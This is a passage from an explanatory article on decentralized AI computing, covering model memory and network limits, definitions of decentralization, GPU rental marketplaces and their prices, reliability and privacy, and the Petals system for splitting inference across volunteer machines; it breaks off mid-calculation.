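# Decentralized and peer-to-peer networks for AI inference and training

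## What "decentralized" means for AI computing

Decentralized AI computing means running or training AI models on computers that belong to many separate owners and exchange data over the ordinary internet. In the usual, centralized arrangement, a single company fills a building with thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), connects them with very fast cables and decides what runs on them. Researchers, volunteers and start-ups have been trying to work without such a data center. Some rent out strangers' GPUs, some split one model among many people's machines, and others train new models with participants who have never met and may leave at any time. A few of these networks pay their participants in digital tokens.

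People call all of this decentralized, but they also use the word for several arrangements that have little in common with it. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model runs and learns, because the physical demands of that work explain why data centers became the normal place to do it.

### How a model runs and how it learns

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model without further help from the people who trained it. The weights are arranged in layers, often several dozen, which transform incoming data one after another. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

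Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The computer passes the text so far through all the layers in order and obtains a probability for every possible next token. It picks one token, adds it to the text and goes through the layers again. In this basic procedure, a 500-token answer takes 500 passes, which must run one after another because each new pass needs the token from the previous one.

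The weights need to be in fast memory during all this. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits brings that down to 35 gigabytes but usually lowers quality somewhat. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so even the rounded version does not quite fit, and a long conversation requires additional working memory. An H100, a common data-center GPU, has 80 gigabytes, so the 16-bit version needs two.

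Training repeats one step many times, each time with a new batch of text. The computer runs the batch through the model and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. It then calculates how that error would change if each weight changed slightly. These numbers, one per weight, make up the gradient. A procedure called the optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training takes far more memory than inference because the computer has to store the gradient and the optimizer's records as well as the weights. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

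No single GPU can do this for a large model, so engineers divide the work. In data parallelism, every machine holds the whole model and processes different text. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same update. This requires every participant to have a powerful machine and gives each of them a full copy of the weights. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only some consecutive layers and passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers. During training, gradients travel back the other way. Smaller machines can therefore take part, and no participant has to receive the complete model. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer. It requires so much communication that data centers normally confine it to the GPUs of one server, as *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains in its account of an internet training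 system built by the start-up Pluralis Research.

### Data-center cables and home connections

All these methods need machines to communicate, and a home connection is thousands of times worse for this than a data center's. The properties that matter are a link's bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and its delay (how long a signal takes to arrive). The data-center figures below come from Avraham and colleagues and from a 512-GPU cluster described in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). The business connection is an example from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and the home upload speed is from its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The last column is calculated by division.

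| Link | Bandwidth | Delay | Time to copy 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between GPUs in one server | Hundreds of gigabytes per second | A few microseconds | Under a second |
| InfiniBand, between servers in one data center | 400 gigabits per second | A few microseconds | About 3 seconds |
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 100 milliseconds | About 2 minutes |
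| Typical home upload | 60 megabits per second | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | About 5 hours |

Low bandwidth is mainly a problem for training, because ordinary data parallelism exchanges a gradient at every step, and a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, naively over home connections would take about 5,000 years, with each update taking about eight days to send. For inference, delay is the bigger problem. If ten machines hold successive layers and each hop between them takes 50 milliseconds, the network adds half a second to every token, however fast the GPUs are.

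Slow links are only part of the difficulty. According to Avraham and colleagues, conventional training relies on a fast network of known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware that the operator owns. Even under these conditions, Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and because the machines advance in lockstep, one failure can stall all of them. Meta could at least count on replacing a broken machine, but in an open network the participants own the machines and switch them off when they please. This coming and going, known as churn, is normal.

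Volunteer computing avoided most of these problems by choosing suitable tasks. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, and BOINC, a general platform for scientific projects, send each home computer a separate piece of work that it can finish without contacting any other volunteer. Training a single model is harder to divide, but Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* that volunteers could do it. They recruited 40 people, 30 of them Bengali speakers, to train a small Bengali language model called sahajBERT. The volunteers contributed time on 91 devices, many of them free cloud accounts, and the organizers added 16 rented GPUs. Each device worked at its own pace, and the devices exchanged gradients only after jointly processing a very large batch, which kept communication rare. Training took eight days, 1.8 times as fast as the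 organizers' comparison run on eight data-center GPUs, and the finished model performed comparably to much larger ones on two Bengali tests. However, it had only 17 million parameters, about a four-thousandth of the 70-billion-parameter example above. The collaboration was also less open than the paper's title suggests, because participants needed a place on an allowlist and at least one of a few "backbone" machines had to be online at all times to receive newcomers.

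### Location, ownership and control

The sahajBERT hardware belonged to many people in many places, but the organizers used the allowlist to control who could take part. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) found that computer science has used "decentralized" for over half a century without agreeing on a definition, and that writers often treat it as a synonym for "distributed". They propose that anyone who calls a system decentralized should specify which aspect is decentralized, such as ownership or authority. A system can be spread over many machines and still be centralized under one authority.

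Decentralization in AI computing involves three separate questions: where the hardware is, who owns it, and who sets the rules and admits participants. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, drew a similar distinction in an influential essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. Among other things, he separated the number of computers in a system from the number of people or organizations that ultimately control them. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain projects, replied that "decentralized" should refer only to power, since engineers can already call the machines "redundant" or "fault tolerant." That is a fair point if the question is who can refuse to host a model, but location also matters because governments can find a large data center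 much more easily than a thousand scattered servers.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives policymakers a grid that classifies training by the number of parties and the number of places involved. It calls training by one party in many places "distributed", as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and training by many parties in many places "decentralised". Its example of the latter is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors on several continents. But the paper's written definition of "decentralised" also requires that no central entity coordinate the training. INTELLECT-1 does not meet this requirement because only approved contributors could join, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Covenant-72B* when they compare it with their own run. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol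 was fully decentralized when they wrote. Four cases that are hard to classify show why the grid needs a third dimension for control.

| Case | Where the hardware stands | Who owns it | Who sets the rules and admits participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's linked data centers | Several distant sites | One company | The same company |
| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 | One cluster | One firm commands all of it, owned or rented | The same firm |
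| Covenant-72B, an open training run | Many sites | Many parties | Anyone with the hardware may join; a scoring process selects whose work counts |
| A GPU marketplace run by a company | Many sites, including homes | Many parties | The company |

GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* reports that Microsoft has connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a private fiber-optic network that lets the sites work on one training job, and attributes the distance between them to the availability of land and power. A signal takes about 6 milliseconds to make the trip, at about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, and doesn't compete with other traffic. Epoch AI calls this kind of system "decentralized" and works through a hypothetical example in which a developer trains across 23 sites on 4,800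 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The term is reasonable as a description of geography, but it can seriously mislead readers because one company, usually among the largest in the industry, still controls the whole network.

The confusion over INTELLECT-3 comes from its developer's reputation for training over the internet. Prime Intellect had made its name with such runs, among them *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used scattered machines for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts problems and the attempts that score well are strengthened. For INTELLECT-3, however, Senghaas and colleagues report that they used 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 64 servers, all on one InfiniBand network, for two months. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, a base model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published, and trained it further into a reasoning model with 106 billion parameters. The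 team published the weights and the training software for anyone to download, but that does not make the training decentralized, and the model's strong test scores are not evidence about training over the internet.

Covenant-72B is nearly the reverse. Its developers kept no list of approved participants, which makes the run permissionless, meaning open to anyone who meets published technical conditions. Lidin and colleagues expected every node (one participant's machine or tightly linked group of machines) to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the 1.1 terabytes calculated earlier for training a model of this size, while a gaming PC has far too little. Servers of this type are normally in data centers. A run can therefore be open to everyone without permission even though only a small number of people have the hardware to join.

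The marketplace in the last row has the most widely dispersed hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* covers companies that pitch an "Airbnb for AI inference". The comparison is apt because, as on Airbnb, the hosts own the property but a company runs the listings. Where the company also handles accounts and payments, it can turn away customers or hosts much as any cloud provider can, even though it may own no GPUs.

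### Federated learning and the home computer

Discussions of decentralized AI often include two other ways of computing outside a single data center. Federated learning looks similar because many devices each train a copy of a model, but its purpose is to keep data where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for phone data that were too private or too large to collect. The phones train locally and send only model updates to a central server, which combines them. The standard survey of the field, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), includes coordination by such a server in its definition. Federated learning therefore decentralizes the data but keeps control central. It is not specifically designed to gather computing power, and Diskin and colleagues remark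 that it often leaves most of the available power unused.

US government laboratories use it for the same reason. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes three nuclear security laboratories training jointly through a central aggregation server, while restricted data stays at the laboratory that holds it. A project in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) falls between this and the networks that pool computing power. It trained one small model, of 0.6 billion parameters, across the public supercomputers LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. Like an open network, it aimed to combine more capacity than any single allocation provides, but only known institutions could join.

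Running a model on one's own computer involves no network. After downloading the published weights, the user needs nobody's cooperation, even to link several of their own machines with software such as Nvidia's, which Cooter (2026) reports on in *Nvidia lets you build your own AI clusters locally with PAIR software*. Memory limits the size of the model they can run. A person with 32 gigabytes can run a small model independently, but a large one requires other people's hardware, which decentralized networks can provide.

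### Tokens and stake

A company that runs a marketplace can keep its member list and accounts in a private database. Networks that avoid relying on such a company often use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and extend by a common rule so that none of them can rewrite it alone. A token is a unit that the ledger assigns to an account. Holders can send tokens to each other and often sell them for ordinary money, so a network can pay people for GPU time without identifying them. The ledger normally records registrations and payments, while the model itself runs on participants' GPUs as it would on any others.

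When accounts are anonymous, one person can open a thousand of them and pose as a thousand participants. This is known as a Sybil attack, and it makes a vote by account worthless. A common remedy is to weight votes by stake, the number of tokens each holder has locked up in the network. An attacker then gains nothing by splitting the same sum among a thousand accounts. Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted Covenant-72B, uses this method. However, it gives wealthier holders more influence, and wealth can become concentrated. Buterin's essay lists a case in which a single exchange holds 70 percent of the staked coins as one of the hidden weaknesses of blockchains.

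### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a party or service whose refusal would stop or seriously hinder the use of a model. Refusal is different from breakdown, so a network may survive the loss of any hundred machines and still depend on one company that could decide to shut it down. A single home computer, by contrast, fails whenever it loses power, but no outsider can control what it runs.

Kryś and colleagues identify two forms of central control. Updates to the model may all pass through one server, or an organization may tell each GPU what to do and manage the resources. A network with open admission can still have either. Pluralis described its training run as permissionless, and no single process drove the training. Lightweight programs called trainers routed each batch of text through the machines that held the layers, choosing one machine for each stage of the model. But Avraham and colleagues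 also describe a single component called the Authorizer, which checks each newcomer's software, admits the newcomer and assigns the layers to work on. Whoever runs the Authorizer can keep people out, whatever the published conditions are.

Other chokepoints lie outside the network. Buterin described common-mode failure, in which parts that seem independent fail together because they share a hidden dependency. For example, every node might run the same program, or one manufacturer might have made most of the hardware. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, a large internet company. Lidin and colleagues mention no other role for it in the project. Whether Cloudflare counts as a chokepoint depends on how easily the participants could have switched suppliers. Many companies sell standard storage, so if Cloudflare had refused to serve them, they might have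 faced little more than an interruption. If they had depended on the only team that understood the software, replacing that team would have been much harder.

A refusal also affects training and inference differently. The people who coordinate a training run can end it before the model is finished. Once they publish the weights, they cannot recall the copies or stop anyone who has one from using it. After that, only the suppliers of what the model needs to run could block its use, and a 140-gigabyte model needs memory and GPUs that few individuals own.

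## Renting a stranger's GPU: open marketplaces

Someone who wants to run a model too large for their own computer can rent a bigger machine, or some of its GPUs, from a stranger on an open GPU marketplace. The model runs entirely on that machine, so slow internet connections between machines matter little. But the customer depends on the stranger's hardware, electricity and honesty.

Open GPU marketplaces work in different ways. Vast.ai is a company that lists other people's machines with their prices. Akash runs auctions and records the resulting deals on a blockchain. io.net pools GPUs from independent owners and rewards them with its own token. Salad pays people for the use of their gaming PCs while they are not playing.

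### From listing to lease

An owner first installs the marketplace's software and lists the machine. Vast.ai's *Minimal Requirements for Verification* describes a self-test that checks the machine's configuration and simulates real workloads. A machine that passes is eligible for a "verified" label but isn't guaranteed one. According to the company's *Understanding Verification*, proprietary software decides based on the machine's uptime, hardware, deep-learning benchmark score, and current supply and demand. A sound machine can therefore go unverified because few customers want its GPU. Vast.ai says this process involves no manual intervention, but its *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* describes verified hosts as "manually tested", so it is unclear how much human checking the label involves. Akash relies on independent auditors, who inspect a provider's hardware and publish signed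 statements on the blockchain, according to Akash Network's *Architectural Overview*. Customers can choose to see only audited providers.

The next step is to agree on a price. On Vast.ai the host sets a fixed hourly rate. Customers who want to pay less can bid for an "interruptible" rental, which Vast.ai may pause when somebody offers more. Akash uses a reverse auction, in which the sellers compete. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the customer posts a request to the blockchain, providers bid to host it, and the customer accepts a bid, which creates the lease. Each bid also shows the provider's region and past uptime, so the customer may not choose the cheapest. Salad sets the prices itself, and customers choose among four priority levels. According to Salad's *Priority Pricing* (2026), a job at a higher level can push a cheaper one off its machine.

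Akash customers pay through escrow. They deposit a credit tied to the US dollar, which the network holds and releases to the provider a little at a time, as each block is added to the blockchain. The payments stop if the customer's software stops running. Older Akash documentation also describes a deposit that providers must make to bid. Customers don't need to understand tokens, because the network's web console accepts credit cards.

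The customer's software arrives as a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The host's machine unpacks the image and runs it in a compartment separate from those of other customers. For a language model, the customer would typically package a serving program that downloads the weights when it starts. Providers on Akash bid based on hardware requirements and a price limit. The customer sends the full specification only after the lease exists, and sends it directly to the provider rather than through the blockchain, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*. This order affects who can refuse a model, because a provider can commit before it knows exactly what it will run, although it can close the lease afterwards.

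If the machine disappears, the consequences depend on the marketplace. A closed lease on Akash is final, so the customer has to find another provider and start again. Vast.ai's *Rental Types FAQ* promises that a fixed-price rental "cannot be interrupted", which protects the customer from other bidders but not from a power cut. Salad automatically moves the job to another PC, which must first download the image. Any files on the old machine are lost, so a customer with a long-running job needs to save its progress elsewhere.

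### Whose machines they are, and how many

Salad relies more on home computers than the other marketplaces do. Its *SCE Architectural Overview* reports that owners, whom the company calls "chefs", leave their gaming PCs idle for an average of 22 hours a day, and that the owners in one 30-day sample came from 156 countries. Owners must install a Windows application, which requests work when they are away and lets them choose which types to accept. The network also includes servers and some machines in esports arenas.

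Vast.ai offers GPUs from both individuals and professional data centers. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested it for the November 2025 edition of its *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*. In the firm's review, *Vast.ai*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe renting a machine in Czechia whose owner the site did not name. Its IP address pointed to two possible companies. A customer in that position can't tell whether the host owns the machine or is reselling capacity rented from someone else.

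Akash describes its providers as data centers, but its price list also includes gaming cards, some of them ten years old. When Nanos and colleagues, in *Akash Network*, tried to rent from these providers, they found "a supposed 64 active providers" but could not get an H100 or its successor, the H200. They then requested an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. Akash's supply may have improved since then. The company reports H100 bids between $2.04 and $3.16 an hour on November 3, 2026, but prices are weak evidence of how many GPUs a customer could actually rent.

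| Marketplace | Main suppliers | Evidence of supply | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Individuals and data centers | About 2,000 budget machines; 10 offers of H100s on May 31, 2026 (independent analysis) | Lists and verifies machines, handles payment |
| Akash | Independent providers, described as data centers | 64 providers claimed, no H100 obtainable in the 2025 test | Runs the web console and card payments; the blockchain handles bids, leases and escrow |
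| io.net | Independent owners | Company counts only, which fell from 600,000 to 10,000 connections in April 2024 | Admits and blocks devices, issues rewards |
| Salad | Mostly owners of gaming PCs | "Tens of thousands" of nodes (company figure) | Sets prices, picks the machine, distributes images, replaces lost nodes, bans hosts |

The Vast.ai figures come from Basu (2026), *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, a study of a cryptocurrency that competes for the same GPUs. Basu also counted exactly 64 offers for each of three popular gaming cards, which suggests that the site limited the number of results and there may have been more. The count of ten H100 offers is probably complete, and it is very small for a chip that large clouds own by the thousand.

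Published figures for the size of Salad's network vary widely. TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* put it at more than 60,000 GPUs, while Salad advertised over 450,000 "compute providers" in a press release. Both could be true, because a company can count everyone who has ever signed up, but customers can only use PCs that are switched on and idle. The "tens of thousands" in Salad's documentation is the safer figure.

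### The fake GPUs at io.net

In April 2024, critics including the former pharmaceutical executive Martin Shkreli questioned whether io.net had as many GPUs as it advertised. Ahmad Shadid, the founder and then chief executive, replied in a post on X. He said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect to the network in what he called a Sybil attack, and that the team had spent days separating them from real ones. The Block quotes his account in *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

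The attackers wanted a larger share of io.net's expected airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to early participants in which those who connected more GPUs were expected to receive more. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some participants used virtualized GPUs and that others exploited leaked user IDs to make nonexistent nodes appear in the network's public directory. The company had some warning from an earlier "fake worker" incident, for which the team believed it had found a workaround, according to its own notes in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*.

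io.net responded by adding firewalls and security patches and making suppliers restart and update their software before reconnecting. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), a Chinese-language news report, adds that this happened while io.net was recording who qualified for its first round of rewards. Active connections, a total the company had been showing to the public, dropped from 600,000 to 10,000. Some of the 590,000 that disappeared belonged to genuine suppliers who had not yet updated, but nobody outside the company could say how many.

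io.net's underlying weakness was that it rewarded suppliers for being connected, even if nobody rented their GPUs. A marketplace that pays only for rentals gives suppliers much less reason to fake hardware, because a customer who rents a nonexistent GPU will notice within minutes and stop paying.

### What an hour costs

The H100 is the easiest GPU to compare because nearly every provider rents it out. The Akash price below comes from Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing*, the Vast.ai median from Basu, and the rest from Narahari (2026), *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. Narahari writes for Akash's blog and so has an interest in the outcome. However, he or she took the cloud companies' rates from an independent price index and checked them against the companies' own price lists.

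| Provider | Terms | Price per H100-hour | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Interruptible | From about $1.73 | September 12 |
| Akash | Average of recent bids | $2.73 | November 25 |
| Vast.ai | Median of ten offers | $4.18 | May 31 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | On demand | $6.88 | September 12 |
| Google Cloud | On demand, eight GPUs together | $11.06 | September 12 |

Suppose a customer wants to serve an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters for a day. At 16 bits per weight, the model needs two H100s, which cost 2 × 24 × $2.73, or about $131, at Akash's average rate. The same GPU-hours cost about $330 at the AWS rate. Narahari's price table lists AWS H100s singly or in groups of eight, so a customer who wants both GPUs in one server would have to rent all eight, for about $1,321. A 4-bit version of the model fits on a single H100 for $66 on Akash, or on two RTX 4090s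 for about $17, although the gaming cards would be slower. These estimates assume that the machines are available at the average price and exclude charges for storage and ordinary processors.

Marketplaces are not always the cheapest option. Lambda, a specialized cloud with fixed prices, listed the same type of H100 at $3.99 an hour in September, slightly less than the median offer on Vast.ai in May. Large clouds also sell interruptible capacity. Narahari puts the usual discount at AWS at 60 to 80 percent, which would bring an H100 down to between $1.38 and $2.75 an hour, about what the marketplaces charge. Much of the price gap therefore comes from comparing rentals that can be interrupted, or that carry few guarantees, with rentals that carry much stronger ones.

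Prices can also move quickly because owners can sell their GPUs' time to anyone. On May 15, 2026, developers released mining software for Pearl, a cryptocurrency that pays people for multiplying matrices. Basu found from Vast.ai's price history that the share of budget GPUs in use rose from 57 to 94 percent and their prices rose by 38 percent. Prices of data-center GPUs, which miners used less, rose by about 15 percent over the same period. Basu attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to Pearl, assuming that both groups' prices would otherwise have risen by the same percentage. That assumption is hard to verify, but budget prices had been flat for six months and jumped within days of the release. Basu also cites a video in which a miner describes moving five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl.

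The market was already tight when this happened. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out early in the year, and that one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. Customers who turn to a marketplace because the large clouds are full may find GPUs scarce there too, because others have done the same.

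### How often the machines fail

The most detailed figures on interruptions come from Salad itself. In 2025 the company ran 100 containers for seven days at its highest priority level, on all its types of consumer GPU, and published the results in its *Service Performance and Reliability Overview* (2026). Half of the containers were running within 10 minutes and 90 percent within 40. Over the week, 182 runs ended because the machine became unavailable or Salad reassigned the job, and only 25 containers stayed on the same machine throughout.

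Salad reports that the interrupted runs lasted 35 hours on average. This figure understates the machines' reliability because it leaves out runs that were still going when the test ended. Dividing the total running time by the number of interruptions gives about one interruption per 92 hours on each machine. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3 training run had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, but that difference can't explain a gap of several hundredfold.

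How much losing a machine matters depends on the job. Salad replaced lost machines quickly enough that, on average, more than 99 percent of the requested containers were running at any time, and the figure never fell below 94 percent. A business that generates images on 100 separate PCs can send a failed request to another PC with little disruption. Salad recommends renting 5 to 10 percent more machines than the work requires. Someone who rents a single machine has no backup and gets no warning before losing it. Salad advises against using the service for a single machine that must always be available.

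Vast.ai instead gives each host a reliability score based on how often the machine is online and how often rentals end abnormally, according to *Section C · Economics & operations*, an independent guide to the marketplace. New hosts have no record yet, so they start with a placeholder score. For verification, Vast.ai favors machines with at least 99.99 percent uptime, which would allow less than an hour of downtime a year, but this preference doesn't show how much uptime customers get on average. Nanos and colleagues call the platform's reliability "unpredictable", but the one machine they describe worked, so their judgment seems to rest more on how such marketplaces operate than on measured failures.

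SemiAnalysis placed Vast.ai in Bronze, the lowest tier it recommends, and put Akash and Salad one tier lower, in "Underperforming". These ratings partly reflect the needs of customers who want to join many servers into a cluster. Nanos and colleagues criticize Vast.ai for lacking the usual tools for this, but someone serving one model from one machine does not need them. The failure to get any GPU from Akash is more serious because it would affect every kind of customer.

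### What the owner can see

A container protects customers from each other but offers little protection from the machine's owner, who controls the operating system and can, with some skill, read the disk and memory. Encrypting the files protects them only in storage, because an ordinary GPU needs decrypted weights and text. If the model's weights are already public, the main risk is that the owner reads the users' questions and the model's answers. A company running its own private model also risks having its weights copied and losing control over who can run the model.

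The marketplaces acknowledge this to different degrees. Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* says that protection from providers "varies significantly" and advises customers not to keep passwords or keys on a rented machine. Akash customers send the provider a specification that includes the program's settings, where developers often put passwords, and any credentials needed to download a private image. Salad keeps images encrypted until they run, watches for intrusions and bans hosts who break its security rules. It reports no known leaks, but tells customers not to use the service for medical data covered by US privacy law. io.net promised in its early notes that encryption would make all transfers meaningless to third parties, but this doesn't protect data from the host that receives it. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted even from the machine's owner, as Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions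 About Model Vault Encrypted* describes, but gaming PCs lack the necessary hardware.

The published checks mostly cover machines, not their owners. Vast.ai's four verification criteria do not include the owner's identity, and Akash's auditors attest to a provider's hardware. The main exception is Vast.ai's "Secure Cloud" filter, which shows only data centers that the company has vetted and that hold a recognized security certificate. Customers who use it get a more accountable host but lose much of the openness that distinguishes a marketplace from an ordinary cloud.

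Customers face few visible checks either. Akash advertises card payment with "no wallet or special account needed", and Vast.ai accepts cards as well as cryptocurrency through Coinbase and Crypto.com. A card gives the company some idea of who is paying, but not of what they intend to run. Salad has the most direct control over what customers run, because every job passes through its system and it can shut one down immediately.

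## Running one model across many machines

Renting a single machine works only if somebody offers one with enough memory for the whole model, and most gaming PCs have too little for the largest models. Split inference avoids this problem by giving each machine some of the model's layers and passing every token through the machines in turn. The best-known such system is Petals, which researchers from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities released in 2022.

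*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a first version of its system built around BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, so volunteers would need 44 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. Storing the weights in 8 bits reduces that to 22 cards and halves the number of times data must cross the internet for each token. The compression had almost no effect on quality, with BLOOM averaging 70.1 percent on three standard tests at 16 bits and 70.3 percent at 8.

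### How Petals produces a token

In Petals, a server is a participant's machine that runs some of the model's layers, and a client is a program that uses the model. One computer can be both. The client keeps only the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, called vectors, and back. For BLOOM, this table takes about 12 gigabytes of ordinary memory and doesn't need a GPU. Each server holds as many consecutive layers as fit on its GPU.

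Generating text then works as follows:

1. The client checks which servers hold which layers, measures the delay to each, and picks the chain that should take the least total time. The list of servers is in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store jointly.
2. The client converts the prompt into vectors and sends them to the first server.
3. Each server runs its layers and sends the result to the next server, with a copy to the client.
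4. The client uses the last server's output to calculate the probability of every possible next token, and picks one.
5. The client sends the new token's vector to the first server, and the process repeats.

In step 5 the client can send just one token because each server caches the information that each of its layers needs about all the previous text. For a model the size of GPT-3, the caches take up a total of 9.6 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens of text.

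The client keeps copies of all the inputs to each server because a server's cache is lost if it disconnects. When that happens, the client finds another server with the same layers, or several that cover them together, and sends all the past inputs at once. The replacement rebuilds the cache, and text generation continues from where it stopped. The other servers in the chain don't have to redo anything.

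Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested this recovery method in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), using a smaller BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters. They split the model among four GPUs in one computer and made transfers between the GPUs fail at random. They compared the method with restarting the whole text after each failure and with keeping no cache, which means reprocessing all the earlier text for every new token. The table shows tokens per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

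| Share of transfers that failed | Petals | Restarting | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 15.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.76 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.17 | Not finished in an hour | 0.89 |

When nothing failed, Petals was slower than the method that restarts after a failure, which Borzunov and colleagues attribute to their less mature software, but it handled frequent failures far better. The harshest conditions in the table are probably much worse than a real swarm would face. With four transfers per token, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means losing a server about every 250 tokens. Salad's gaming PCs each had about one interruption per 92 hours, so a chain of ten would lose a machine roughly every nine hours, and most conversations would finish before then.

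Clients can also fine-tune a model through Petals by training a small set of extra parameters, which they keep on their own machines. The servers pass gradients back through their layers but never change the weights, so several people can train different versions on the same servers at the same time.

### Deciding who holds which layers

Every token has to pass through every layer, so the swarm can work only as fast as its scarcest layer allows. If no server holds layer 30, for example, nobody can use the model.

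Petals has no central scheduler to prevent this, so each new server chooses which layers to hold. It measures the speed of its GPU and its internet connection and uses the lower as its throughput. It then adds up the throughput of the servers already holding each layer, and chooses the consecutive layers where the total is lowest. Suppose the totals for a six-layer model are 50, 50, 20, 20, 50 and 50 tokens per second. A new server that can hold two layers at 30 tokens per second would choose the third and fourth, which raises the throughput of the whole swarm from 20 to 50.

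Servers also leave, so the remaining ones regularly check whether they should switch layers. A server switches only if it estimates that switching would raise the swarm's total throughput by at least 20 percent, because switching erases the caches it holds for its current users.

Borzunov and colleagues tested these rules in 2023 with 206 simulated servers that differed in speed and memory. The number online varied between 15 and 110 in a daily cycle. Throughput stayed within 10 to 15 percent of the theoretical maximum most of the time. When servers picked their layers at random, the swarm usually couldn't form a complete chain and produced nothing. The simulation used no GPUs, so it tested only the method of assigning layers.

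### How fast Petals ran

The 2023 experiments used BLOOM at 8 bits per weight and Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, at 4 bits. Most of the experiments used servers in one place, with software imitating slower connections. The table shows the tokens per second a single client received, and the delays are round-trip times.

| Model and servers | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms |
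|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B on three T4s (16 GB each) | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| BLOOM on three A100s (80 GB each) | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| BLOOM on 12 smaller virtual servers | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

The most realistic test used 14 actual servers in Europe and North America. They belonged to individuals and university laboratories, had five types of GPU, and connected to the internet at 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. Four were behind firewalls. Together they ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would have taken ten minutes.

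The main alternative for someone with a single GPU was slower still. Offloading means keeping the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and copying them to the GPU as they are needed. BLOOM takes up 176 gigabytes at 8 bits, and a fast connection between memory and GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so each token needs at least 5.5 seconds even if the GPU takes no time. Borzunov and colleagues gave the advantage of Petals as "up to 10×", which roughly matches the fastest BLOOM result in the table. The 14 real servers were only 4.6 times as fast as offloading at that 5.5-second minimum. Actual offloading software took about 20 seconds per token on the A100s.

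The advantage almost disappeared for bulk work. When processing 64 short texts at once, the 14 servers handled 179 tokens per second, compared with a calculated limit of 170 for offloading on one GPU. Offloading does well here because the computer can use each layer for all 64 texts before replacing it with the next.

### Why delay limits one conversation

The table also shows that network delay affected speed more than bandwidth did. Cutting bandwidth tenfold slowed BLOOM by 3 percent on three servers and not at all on twelve. Raising the delay to 100 milliseconds added about 0.2 seconds per token on three servers and 0.9 seconds on twelve.

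A simple example explains this. Suppose that a user's computer and four others each hold a fifth of a 70-billion-parameter model. Every token makes five hops, including the one back to the user. If each hop takes 40 milliseconds and each machine computes for 20 milliseconds, one token takes

5 × (40 + 20) = 300 milliseconds,

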